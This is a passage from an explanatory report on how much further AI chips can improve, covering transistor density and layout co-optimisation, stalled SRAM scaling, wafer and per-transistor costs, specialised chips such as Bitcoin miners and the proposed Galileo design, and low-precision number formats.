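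Manufacturers can raise density by printing every feature smaller or by rearranging the features. For decades, nearly all of the increase came from smaller printing. Each new process node, or generation of manufacturing, halved the area of a circuit. According to a post from Cadence, which makes chip-design software, simple gates, memory cells and whole processors all became denser at the same rate.

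Rearranging cell layouts has since supplied a growing share of the gains. The industry calls this design-technology co-optimisation (DTCO), because process engineers and circuit designers have to change their rules together. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, says in *What is DTCO?* that the approach has played a big role in the company's recent performance gains.

TSMC's 5 nm process gives a rough idea of how much density comes from tighter layouts and how much from finer printing. According to press coverage quoted in a forum post by erek, a test chip measured 17.92 square millimetres and would have measured 25.1 without co-optimisation, so layout made it 1.4 times as dense. TSMC claimed a total gain of 1.84 times over its 7 nm process. If that applies to the test chip too, finer printing contributed a factor of only 1.31. It may not apply, because the 1.84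 probably describes pure logic, and a test chip also contains memory and other circuits.

### The geometry of a cell

Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as logic gates, which sit in rows of equal height like bricks in a wall. (Arranging cells and larger blocks across a whole chip is a separate problem.) Wires run across each cell at a regular spacing, the metal pitch, and each position for a wire is a track. The transistors' gates, the electrodes that switch them, also stand at a regular spacing, the gate pitch. A cell therefore has the area

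$$A = (\text{tracks} \times \text{metal pitch}) \times (\text{gate spacings} \times \text{gate pitch})$$

Finer printing reduces the two pitches, and better layout reduces the two counts.

ASAP7, a simulated 7 nm process that universities use for research, has a metal pitch of 36 nanometres and a gate pitch of 54 nanometres, so the name of a process is now a poor guide to its dimensions. A simple inverter in the original design is 7.5 tracks high and three gate pitches wide, or 270 by 162 nanometres.

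Cutting a cell's height from 7.5 tracks to 6 saves 20% of its area. Going from 6 to 5 saves 17% of the remaining area, and going from 5 to 4 saves 20%. Each track is a larger share of a shorter cell, so these savings don't shrink as they do under Amdahl's law. But few tracks are left to remove, because a cell needs power, ground and enough tracks to connect its transistors. Researchers have designed cells with as few as two tracks, but some had to be wider, which offset part of the area saved.

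Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* describes the gate pitch as barely shrinking. One gate pitch has to hold the gate, insulation on both sides and a metal contact. A shorter gate leaks more current, thinner insulation adds capacitance, and a narrower contact has more resistance.

Another post from Cadence describes a planned 3 nm process in which the metal pitch falls from 32 to 21 nanometres but the gate pitch stays at 42. This reduces cell area by only a third, whereas a full node should halve it. To make up the difference, designers would also have to remove about a quarter of the tracks, for example by going from 6.5 to 5. The gate pitch has hardly changed since those plans. The VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) reports that Samsung's experimental stacked transistors of 2026, which have the smallest gate pitch of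 their type, are still at 42 nanometres.

### Layout steps that work once

In the transistors that became standard in the 2010s, current flows through thin vertical fins of silicon. More fins carry more current but make the cell taller, so chipmakers first shrank cells by removing fins. TSMC went from three or four fins per transistor at 16 nm to two at 7 nm, according to *TSMC's Innovations in Physical Design for Semiconductor Scaling* (Nenni, 2025).

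The remaining fins have to be taller to carry the same current. Wang, Hsu and colleagues, in *Six-track Standard Cell Libraries with Fin Depopulation, Contact over Active Gate*, calculated how much taller for ASAP7. Current flows along both sides and the top of a fin, so a fin of height $h$ and width $w$ has a conducting surface of $2h+w$. For two fins of height $h'$ to replace three of height $h$,

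$$3(2h+w) = 2(2h'+w)$$

With $h=32$ and $w=6.5$ nanometres, $h'$ is about 50, and 49 worked best in simulations of the redesigned cells. Replacing those two fins with one, the last reduction possible, would by the same formula require a fin about 101 nanometres tall and still only 6.5 wide. TSMC's 2 nm process replaces fins with horizontal sheets stacked inside the gate. These sheets can have any width, but a narrower sheet also carries less current.

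The contact that connects a gate to the wires above it also took up space, because designers used to put it in the gap between a cell's two rows of transistors to keep it clear of other contacts. Placing it over the transistor frees that gap, but in ASAP7 it reduces the clearance between contacts from 14 nanometres to 4. Intel reported that moving the contact cut chip area by 10%, a reduction that designers can make only once.

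Neighbouring cells need a break in the silicon to stop current passing between them. Intel's 14 nm process used two dummy gates for this and its 10 nm process only one, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2018*. The change saves one gate spacing per cell, which is a third of the width of a simple inverter but only a twentieth of the width of a cell 20 spacings wide. The remaining dummy gate has to stay because it separates the cells.

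Wang and colleagues tested all three steps by designing six-track libraries of about 200 cells each and using them to lay out five circuits, including a graphics processor and a neural network. Using fewer fins saved 8.3% of the chip's original area, placing contacts over the gates saved another 9.3%, and narrowing the break saved another 2.5%, for a total of about 20%. ASAP7 is only a simulation, but the area it saved by moving the contacts is close to Intel's figure.

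The cells themselves shrank by much more than 20%. The inverter became a fifth shorter and a third narrower, which cut its area by 47%. Wiring explains the difference, because smaller cells have fewer points where a wire can reach them, so the layout software has to leave more empty space. In the cells with fewer fins but old-style contacts, each input had an average of 4.6 such points, down from 5.9, and some had only one. Moving the contacts brought the average back to 5.9. Removing fins therefore gave its full benefit only when combined with the new contacts. All three steps helped less in circuits with unusually dense connections.

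Manufacturers are now moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. This frees space for signal wires on the front and allows thicker power wires, which waste less energy. TSMC's first process with this feature is A16. Compared with N2P, a 2 nm process without it, A16 is 8–10% faster at the same power or uses 15–20% less power at the same speed, and it is 7–10% denser. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, expects TSMC's version to allow shorter cells than Intel's. He reports that makers of high-performance chips want backside power and makers of phone chips don't, because of its cost. Moving the power wires off the front gives a one-time gain, although engineers can still shrink the wires on the back.

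Stacking is the largest layout change still to come. Logic cells contain two types of transistor, which now sit side by side. Putting one on top of the other could save up to half the area. At the 2026 VLSI symposium, Samsung presented stacked transistors with three sheets each, and Intel presented stacked inverters at a gate pitch of 45 nanometres. Factories have to make the upper transistors without damaging the lower ones, and IBM reported lower transistors that withstand more than 900°C. None of the processes TSMC has announced through 2029 stacks transistors in this way.

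Stacking could in principle continue beyond two layers. The second layer doubles density, but the third raises it by only half and the fourth by a third. Each layer also adds manufacturing steps and heat, and the heat has to escape through the same area of chip.

### What a new node brings

The table lists TSMC's own claims. Customers can get the full speed gain or the full power reduction, but not both. The figures for newer processes come from TSMC (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The 3 nm figures come from Shilov's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*.

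| Process | Production | Compared with | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 (5 nm) | 2020 | N7 (7 nm) | +15% | −30% | 1.84× (logic) |
| N3E (3 nm) | 2023 | N5 | +18% | −34% | 1.3× |
| N2 (2 nm) | 2025 | N3E | +15% | −30% | over 1.15× |
| A16 | 2026–27 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10× |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | +3–4% | −8–10% | 1.02–1.03× (logic) |
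| A14 | 2028 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.2× |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | not stated | not stated | 1.06× |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | not stated | not stated | not stated |

TSMC's density figures aren't all comparable because it uses two measures. "Logic density" counts only logic cells. "Chip density", which most of the table uses, assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits. If logic becomes 1.6 times as dense, roughly TSMC's claim for N3E, and the other half of the chip doesn't shrink, Amdahl's law gives an overall gain of only 1.23. Part of the drop from 1.84 to 1.3 therefore comes from the change of measure. But gains in logic density have also shrunk, from 1.84 at 5 nm to about 1.6 at 3 nm and 1.23 for A14.

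Chip density will rise by a factor of about 1.4 from N3E in 2023 to A14 in 2028, or 7% a year. The chips at the start of this section improved by 28% a year. AI developers can still put more transistors in one package by combining several chips, and TSMC plans 2028 packages with 2.5 times the area of today's. This approach uses more silicon and power rather than getting more from each square millimetre.

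Power savings, by contrast, have not clearly declined yet. The full nodes N5, N3E, N2 and A14 each reduce power by around 30%. Between 2023 and 2028, N2 and A14 together should roughly double the work that a transistor circuit does per joule. However, full nodes now arrive every two to three years instead of about every two.

All of these are a manufacturer's claims about selected circuits, and TSMC's own figures don't always agree. TSMC had announced 30% lower power for 2 nm than for 3 nm, which means 43% more work per joule. But Jones measured the bars of a graph that TSMC showed at a conference in late 2024 and found an efficiency gain of 55%. TSMC left the graph out of the published paper.

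Intel makes similar claims for its 18A process, which introduced backside power and sheet-type transistors. Van Gerven (2025), in *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements*, reports that 18A is over 30% denser than Intel 3 and either runs 18–25% faster or uses 36% less power. Absolute density differs widely between companies. The analysis firm TechInsights, cited in All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, estimates that TSMC's N2 fits about 313 million transistors into a square millimetre of dense logic, compared with 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's 2 nm process.

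Finer printing also still brings gains. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* attributes A14's gains to "dimensional scaling". A13 is mostly an optical shrink, which reduces every length by 3% and so area by 6%. Newer printing machines, called High-NA EUV, can draw finer lines, and Intel plans to use them for its next major process. TSMC has no plans to use them before 2030, and its deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, called them very expensive.

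### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

Every AI chip contains SRAM, the fast memory that holds numbers close to the arithmetic circuits. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. The cell's area fell steadily for decades, but it is the same in TSMC's 2 nm process as in its 5 nm process.

| Process | SRAM cell area (µm²) |
|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 0.0270 |
| TSMC N5 | 0.021 |
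| TSMC N3, first version | 0.0199 |
| TSMC N3E | 0.021 |
| TSMC N2 | 0.021 |
| Intel 4 | 0.0240 |
| Intel 18A | 0.021 |

The N2 figure comes from TSMC's *Memory*. Some press reports, including Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*, give 0.0175 instead. That number was probably an estimate. TSMC had announced only the density of whole memory blocks, about 38 megabits per square millimetre. If cells fill two-thirds of a block, as they did at 7 nm, that density implies a cell area of 0.0175.

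Memory cells fill about 80% of a block in N2, and the rest holds the circuits that read and write them. With the new transistors, 512 cells can share one read-out wire instead of 256, so a block needs fewer of these circuits (LaPedus, 2025, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*). This made N2's memory about 10% denser without shrinking the cell. If cells filled the entire block, density would rise by at most another 25%. TSMC's 2 nm memory design at the 2026 symposium uses less energy per access but is no denser, at 37.4 megabits per square millimetre.

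Logic cells kept shrinking partly because designers removed fins. Fukuzaki points out in *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* that SRAM cells don't have this option, since the densest ones already use as few fins as possible. Backside power doesn't help SRAM much either. Intel found that putting the backside power connections inside the memory cell would make the cell significantly larger.

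WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) illustrates the effect on a whole chip with a hypothetical design that has 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM.

| Process | Chip area (mm²) | SRAM area (mm²) | SRAM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16 nm | 255 | 45 | 18% |
| TSMC 5 nm | 56 | 12.6 | 22% |
| TSMC 3 nm | 44 | 12.6 | almost 30% |

The chip shrinks 4.6-fold in the first step and 1.3-fold in the second. Even if its logic then shrank to nothing, the SRAM would still take up 12.6 square millimetres.

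AI chips that depend heavily on SRAM gain the least from new nodes. If logic becomes 60% denser and SRAM stays the same, a chip with 10% of its area in SRAM becomes about 50% denser, but one with 70% in SRAM becomes only 13% denser. Cerebras, which builds AI chips the size of a whole wafer, moved from 7 nm to 5 nm between its second and third generations. The number of transistors rose by 54%, from 2.6 to 4 trillion, while on-chip memory rose by 10%, from 40 to 44 gigabytes. The small increase in memory was partly the designers' choice, but SRAM's slow progress also meant that extra memory took up a lot of area.

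Manufacturers can get around the stall in SRAM scaling by stacking a memory chip on top of a processor, as AMD has done since 2022. This adds capacity but doesn't make memory cheaper per bit. SRAM cells may shrink again, since the Belgian research institute imec has described a future design with about 60 mebibits per square millimetre, nearly twice the density available in 2022.

### The cost of a transistor

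Smaller transistors are cheaper only if density rises faster than the price of a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but SemiMedia (2025) gives about 2,000 dollars per wafer at 90 nm in 2004, 10,000 at 7 nm, 16,000 at 5 nm and nearly 20,000 at 3 nm. Reports collected by TrendForce disagree about the price at 2 nm. One gives a rise from 20,000 to at least 30,000 dollars, and another gives a rise from 25,000–27,000 to about 30,000.

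Dividing the rise in price by the rise in density gives the change in cost per transistor:

| Step | Wafer price | Density | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm to 5 nm | 1.60× | 1.84× (logic) | −13% |
| 5 nm to 3 nm | 1.25× | 1.3× | −4% |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, larger price rise | 1.50× | 1.15× | +30% |
| 3 nm to 2 nm, smaller price rise | 1.15× | 1.15× | 0% |

These estimates, which ignore inflation and the share of chips with defects, suggest that the cost is close to flat. Whether it is now rising depends on the wafer price, which few people know. Jones estimates from TSMC's accounts that high-volume customers paid thousands of dollars less than $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, and he expects a 2 nm wafer to cost less than $30,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reports rumours of a $45,000 price for A16, which would mean a much steeper rise because A16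 is at most 10% denser than N2P.

Others say the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm, which reached mass production in 2011 and 2012. Milind Shah of Google said in a 2023 course that the cost had stayed flat since 28 nm. His remark is best known through Or-Bach, who made the same claim in 2014 and whose company develops 3D chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors. An article in Asterisk says the cost has risen since 2011, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies.

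Greg Yeric, then at the chip designer ARM, objected to this kind of evidence in a talk described by Cadence. He said that all the graphs of rising costs came from a single report by International Business Strategies, which relied on a model because manufacturers disclose so little. Intel said at the time that its own costs were still falling. The dispute is therefore over whether costs are flat, rising slowly or falling slowly, and nobody in it claims that they still halve with each generation, as they did when wafer prices were stable and density doubled.

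Higher transistor costs have little effect on the price of AI chips. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. At 16,000 dollars per wafer, each chip costs about 270 dollars to manufacture, or twice that if half are defective. An H100 sells for around 30,000 dollars, most of which covers memory, packaging, development and Nvidia's profit. A 30% rise in the cost of a transistor would add less than 1% to that price, and buyers could easily recover the difference through lower power use.

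Flat transistor costs affect which circuits designers put on a chip. When transistors were getting cheaper, dark silicon looked like free space for specialised circuits that would run only occasionally. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues, 2023) argues that this no longer holds for supercomputers, where processors make up more than half of the purchase cost. If each transistor costs as much as it did a generation ago, a specialised circuit has to speed up a large part of the work to justify its cost.

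## Chips built for one task

Engineers can also get more from the transistors they have by leaving out every circuit that a particular job doesn't need. Such a chip is called an application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC. The first gains can be very large. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) reports that Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an ASIC for neural networks, did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the general-purpose chips of its day. It also cites Anton, a 2008 machine for scientific simulations that was 500 times as fast as commodity hardware.

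### The cost of an instruction

An ordinary processor uses far more energy to handle an instruction than to do the simple arithmetic it calls for. An addition on such a processor takes about 70 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), according to a lecture from IIT Guwahati that uses figures the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz presented in 2014. Reading the instruction from on-chip memory takes 25 pJ, reading the registers takes 6 pJ, and control takes nearly all the rest. A circuit that can only add uses less than 1 pJ for the same addition.

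The gap is wider in processors that reorder instructions to save time. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, Dally (2023) reports that one instruction on such a processor, the ARM A-15, takes 250 pJ, while a 16-bit addition in the same 28 nm technology takes 0.032 pJ. Removing everything except the adder would therefore cut energy use by a factor of almost 8,000. Few real tasks come near that saving, because they also have to fetch the numbers they work on. Fetching one from external memory takes about 640 pJ by Dally's figures, more than the whole instruction.

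One way to save the instruction energy is to wire a circuit permanently for one sequence of steps, so that it needs no instructions. The other is to keep the instructions and make each one do more. If an instruction costs $e_i$ whatever it does, each operation costs $e_a$, and each instruction performs $n$ operations, the energy per operation is

$$E = e_a + \frac{e_i}{n}$$

For Nvidia's chips, Dally put $e_i$ at 30 pJ. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 pJ for arithmetic, so its two operations cost about 16 pJ each with the instruction included. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices performs 128 operations and uses 110 pJ for arithmetic, which makes 1.1 pJ per operation. Sharing the instruction has therefore cut the energy by a factor of 14. Getting rid of the instruction altogether would save only another factor of 1.27, or 1.19 for a similar instruction that works on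 8-bit integers. (The 22% and 16% that Dally quotes as overhead for these two instructions are shares of the total energy, including the overhead itself.)

A purpose-built AI chip therefore has much less to gain over a current GPU than the first TPU had over an ordinary processor, though it can still move data more efficiently or leave out unused circuits.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining shows what specialisation can do under nearly ideal conditions. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record. To win, a miner has to find a number that gives a result below a set target when it is combined with the block's data and put through SHA-256, a fixed scrambling function. Nobody knows a better method than guessing. Each guess, or hash, is independent of the others and needs almost no memory, so a chip can make thousands at once without waiting for data. Electricity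 is the main running cost, so miners care most about hashes per joule.

The table gives approximate values. The first three are typical of what miners measured at the time, and the rest follow from manufacturers' specifications for complete machines. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Hardware | Year | Process | Million hashes per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
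| Desktop processor | 2011 | 32 nm | 0.2 |
| Graphics chip | 2010 | 40 nm | 2 |
| FPGA | 2011 | 45 nm | 20 |
| Avalon, an early ASIC | 2013 | 110 nm | 100 |
| Antminer S5 | 2014 | 28 nm | 2,000 |
| Antminer S9 | 2016 | 16 nm | 10,000 |
| Antminer S19 Pro | 2020 | 7 nm | 34,000 |
| Antminer S19 XP | 2022 | 5 nm | 47,000 |
| Antminer S21 XP+ Hydro | 2025 | not stated | 91,000 |
| Antminer S23 Hydro | 2026 | not stated | 105,000 |

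Switching from processors to graphics chips made mining about ten times as efficient, and switching to FPGAs brought another gain of about ten times. The first ASICs were about five times as efficient as the FPGAs, even though they were made with a manufacturing process several generations older.

Efficiency then rose another hundredfold in a little over three years, mostly because miners were catching up with newer manufacturing processes. They had started with old, cheap ones and could afford better ones as competition grew, so they went from 110 nm to 16 nm in a fraction of the time the rest of the industry had needed. After that, they had to wait for new processes like everyone else. From 2016 to 2026, efficiency rose about tenfold, or 26% a year, and the newest machines in the table also benefit from water cooling.

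Fuchs and Wentzlaff found a similar pattern in mining speed per unit of chip area. The best ASIC in their data was about 600,000 times as fast as an AMD desktop processor and almost 600 times as fast as the earliest ASIC. The earliest ASIC was therefore about 1,000 times as fast as the processor. Almost all of the later gain came from better transistors.

One notable improvement to the Bitcoin mining algorithm, ASICBoost, made mining about 20% faster by rearranging its loops. Otherwise, chip designers could do little except fit more copies of the same circuit onto a chip. When miners jumped from 110 nm to 28 nm chips in 15 months, the part of the gain in hashes per joule that was due to design even fell, because the new chips used their transistors less effectively than the old ones.

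### Separating design from transistors

Fuchs and Wentzlaff first estimated what a chip's transistors alone should deliver, so that they could divide a gain between transistors and design. They used data sheets for 1,612 processors and 1,001 graphics chips to estimate how many transistors a chip has from its area and process, and how many can run at once from its power limit. They took the speed and energy use of each transistor from published scaling equations. In their model, an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nm has about 1,000 times the throughput of a 25-square-millimetre chip at 45 nm, but only about 300 times if limited to 800 watts.

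They then defined the chip specialisation return (CSR) as

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{total gain}}{\text{gain expected from the transistors}}$$

If a new chip does twice as much work as an old one but its transistors should allow four times as much, its CSR is 0.5. The new chip is better overall, but its design uses its transistors less effectively than the old design did.

The next table summarises the results. The last two columns are projections of how much further each kind of chip could improve.

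| Chips | Past gain in speed | Part due to design (CSR) | Further gain in speed | Further gain in work per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoders (ASICs) | 64× | below 1 for the fastest | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Graphics chips | 16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 22.5× | up to 6× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin ASICs | 600× | about 2× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the slowest, and its transistors were also faster. But decoding speed increased by less than these two improvements together should have produced.

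Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared graphics chips by their frame rates in 24 games. The first design on a new manufacturing process tended to have a lower CSR than its predecessors, and later designs on the same process recovered. These changes roughly cancelled out, so Nvidia's 16 nm chips had about the same CSR as its 65 nm chips.

Neural networks were the exception. Researchers were still finding better ways to run them, such as a mathematical transform that replaces some multiplications with additions. But the data covered only four years, and CSR had already stopped rising among the fastest designs. AlexNet became 24 times as fast, while VGG-16, the larger of the two networks tested, became only 9 times as fast, partly because it strained the FPGAs' memory and wiring.

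Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe a paradox in a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. A task is worth building a chip for if it is stable, well understood and easy to split into parallel parts. But stable, well-understood tasks leave few new circuit designs to discover, and parallel circuits need more transistors.

In theory, the most specialised chip would store every possible answer and look up the right one. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, it would need a table of $2^{32}$ entries of 32 bits each, or about 17 gigabytes, while a multiplier needs only a few thousand transistors. Useful designs lie somewhere between a general processor and such a table.

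For their projections, Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that transistor scaling would end at 5 nm, as forecast in an industry roadmap at the time. They plotted the best chips in each field against transistor capability and extended the trend to 5 nm in two ways. A straight line gave the optimistic end of each range, and a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of capability adds the same amount, gave the pessimistic end.

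For Bitcoin, the two curves predict a limit of 24 to 82 billion hashes per joule. The 5 nm Antminer S19 XP reached 47 billion. The S23 Hydro exceeds the predicted range at 105 billion, but it probably uses a process beyond 5 nm. The forecast was reasonably accurate for the process it covered but placed the end of scaling too early.

The main weakness of CSR is that any gain made possible by having more transistors counts as the transistors' contribution, not the designer's. If a designer gets 36 times as many transistors and makes them do 36 times as much work, the chip's CSR is exactly 1, although keeping them all busy takes considerable skill. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that even a constant CSR is hard to maintain as chips grow more complex.

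The problem appears when one applies the method to AI chips, of which their study covered only FPGAs. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 had 7.1 billion transistors running at 0.73 GHz, and the H100 has 80 billion at about 1.8 GHz. Transistors times clock rate rose 28-fold, which leaves a factor of about 35 for design out of the thousandfold gain that Dally described. That is close to the factor of 32 that he attributed to shorter numbers and skipped zeros. The method counts his factor of 12.5 for larger instructions as part of the gain from transistors, even though those instructions let Nvidia use so many of the new transistors for arithmetic. How much of the progress came from design therefore depends on whether using extra transistors well counts as design.

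### A 12 nm design against newer chips

*Defying Moore*, a study in Communications of the ACM, puts a much higher value on design. It compares AI chips made with different manufacturing processes, starting from 12 nm, partly because US export controls restrict China's access to 7 nm and finer technology. The study calculates the effects of better transistors and better design separately.

The first extends Amdahl's law. The researchers divided the running time of deep-learning programs into operations limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth (the rate at which data arrives from memory) and by latency (delays that extra arithmetic circuits do little to shorten). With $r$ for the share of time and $s$ for the speed-up of each part,

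$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{r_{\text{bandwidth}}}{s_{\text{bandwidth}}} + \dfrac{r_{\text{arithmetic}}}{s_{\text{arithmetic}}} + \dfrac{r_{\text{latency}}}{s_{\text{latency}}}}$$

From 12 nm to 3 nm, 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits fit in the same area, and each can run 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. The researchers assume that latency-limited operations improve with a power of the extra area. With a square root, they speed up 2.6-fold. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because chipmakers can connect fast memory to an old process as well as to a new one. A language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 10% on latency and 26% on bandwidth therefore speeds up by

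$$\frac{1}{0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6} \approx 2.9$$

The conventional expectation of three doublings in density would have given a gain of 8x. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the gain is only 1.45x. For the wider set of programs in MLPerf, a standard AI benchmark, arithmetic takes about half the time, and the gain from 12 nm to 3 nm is 2.1x.

The 26% of running time that doesn't improve largely determines the overall speed-up, which would be only 3.8 even if all the other operations took no time. If the clock didn't get faster, the speed-up would fall from 2.9 to 2.5. But if memory bandwidth tripled over the same three generations, the speed-up would rise to 5.9.

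The calculation therefore shows how little finer transistors help when nothing else changes. It doesn't predict the speed of real 3 nm chips, which also have faster memory. Between Nvidia's 12 nm V100 and its 7 nm A100, for example, memory bandwidth rose 1.7-fold. The researchers included that increase when they checked their formula against these two chips. The formula overestimated the speed-up for five of the six programs and was right for the sixth. It predicted a 2.3-fold speed-up for BERT, an early language model, and the measured figure was 2.1. For a recommendation system, it predicted 1.8 and the measured figure was 1.2.

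For the other calculation, the researchers designed a chip called Galileo. It consists of many small processors, each with its own memory and a circuit that rearranges matrices. Small programmable cores send data to the processors that will need it, so those processors don't have to request it. One message can deliver the same data to several processors. Galileo also leaves out the large register files and 64-bit arithmetic found in a GPU.

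| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Power (watts) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Galileo's speed in training | 2.2× | | 1.1× | |
| Galileo's work per joule in training | 6× | | 3× | |

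This H100 uses less power than the 700-watt version discussed elsewhere. G7 and the A100 have nearly equal peak arithmetic speeds, so G7's advantage comes from keeping its arithmetic units busier. G7 also works well on small batches of data, while a GPU needs large ones.

Nobody has built Galileo, so its figures are estimates. The researchers recorded the operations in real AI programs and simulated how long Galileo would take to run them. They used standard modelling tools for its area and power. The Nvidia figures come from real chips, so they reflect the imperfections of real hardware and software.

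The design is ambitious compared with Nvidia's V100, which also uses a 12 nm process. The V100 has a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s on 815 square millimetres at 300 watts. G7 would have about four times that peak per square millimetre and per watt. Some of the improvement is plausible, since the V100 also has to handle graphics and scientific computing, but only a working chip could confirm a fourfold improvement in both without better transistors. Galileo also has less than half the memory of competing chips, a serious drawback for large models, and software is a significant hurdle according to the study itself.

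The study's own results suggest that good design can make up for only a limited number of manufacturing generations. Galileo's advantage in training falls from a factor of 2.2 against a 7 nm chip to 1.1 against a 5 nm chip. On BERT training, G5 is slower than the H100, which converts numbers to 8 bits automatically, though designers could add that feature to Galileo too. Nvidia could also adopt Galileo's ideas at 5 nm and gain from both the design and the better transistors, so design is a substitute for better transistors mainly for companies that can't get them.

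### The other transistors in an H100

Counting transistors gives another estimate of how much more chips could gain from specialisation. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* starts from the H100's dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 1.83 GHz, which is about 540,000 operations per clock cycle. Dividing the chip's 80 billion transistors by that number gives about 148,000 transistors per operation.

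The paper estimates the minimum number of transistors from a simple 4-bit multiplier. Its 16 AND gates and 12 adders need 368 transistors, which the researchers round down to 300 to allow for optimisation. The number of gates in the simplest kind of multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit one needs about 16 times as many transistors, or 4,800. The H100 has 31 times that number per operation, but many of its circuits serve other number formats. If at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, as the researchers think likely, it has about ten times the minimum.

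This estimate is accurate only to within a factor of a few, because a 16-bit floating-point multiplier differs from an integer one and half of the operations in a peak performance figure are additions.

Most of the remaining transistors have jobs that a bare multiplier would need someone to do:

- Caches and registers hold about 116 megabytes. At six transistors per bit, that comes to nearly 6 billion transistors, or over 10,000 per operation, which is already twice as many as the multiplier needs.
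- Wiring switches, memory controllers and links to other chips bring in the numbers and carry away the results.
- Control circuits fetch instructions and decide which calculations run next.
- Other arithmetic circuits handle 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and functions such as exponentials, which neural networks also use.
- Nvidia switches off 12 of the 144 processor blocks on each H100 so that it can sell chips with manufacturing defects.

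Designers can reduce some of this overhead. According to the paper, moving from CPUs to GPUs and then to TPUs spreads the overhead of control over more arithmetic units but makes the chip less versatile. A TPU can also do without 64-bit arithmetic. But it still needs local memory and wiring to supply the multipliers with numbers, or they would sit idle.

Versatility is valuable too, because a chip takes years to design and then has to run models that didn't exist when design began. Yazdanbakhsh warns that hardware built for the language models of 2020 may soon be outdated if newer models use a different attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another. The designers of Bitcoin mining chips never faced that risk, which is one reason they could strip so much out of their chips.

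A tenfold excess of transistors need not raise an H100's energy use tenfold, because a transistor uses little energy while it isn't switching, and in a typical chip only about 10% switch in any cycle. In Dally's figures for matrix instructions, fetching and decoding the instruction and its numbers takes only about a fifth of the energy. Replacing the other circuits with ten times as many multipliers would require a way to power them all, and the H100 already draws 700 watts. To do much more arithmetic within that limit, designers have to reduce the energy used by each operation, most directly by using shorter numbers.

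## Number formats and matrix units in AI chips

Since 2012, Nvidia has moved the fastest arithmetic on its AI chips from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones. It has also replaced instructions that perform two operations with instructions that perform hundreds or more. These changes explain most of the rise in peak performance. Neither can continue for long, because designers can halve the width of a 4-bit number only twice more, and large instructions leave little overhead to remove.

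### From 32 bits to 4

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit $s$, an exponent $e$ that sets its size and a fraction $f$ that sets its exact value. If the fraction has $m$ bits, the number equals

$$(-1)^s \times \left(1+\frac{f}{2^m}\right) \times 2^{\,e-b}$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset that allows negative powers. Extra exponent bits widen the range of numbers, and extra fraction bits place them closer together. The names of the shortest formats give the split, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits (M stands for mantissa, another word for the fraction).

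| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.4% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 11% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% |

The errors are larger for numbers close to zero. BF16 covers the range of FP32 with much less precision. Its wide range suits training because gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step adjusts the model's weights, can be extremely small.

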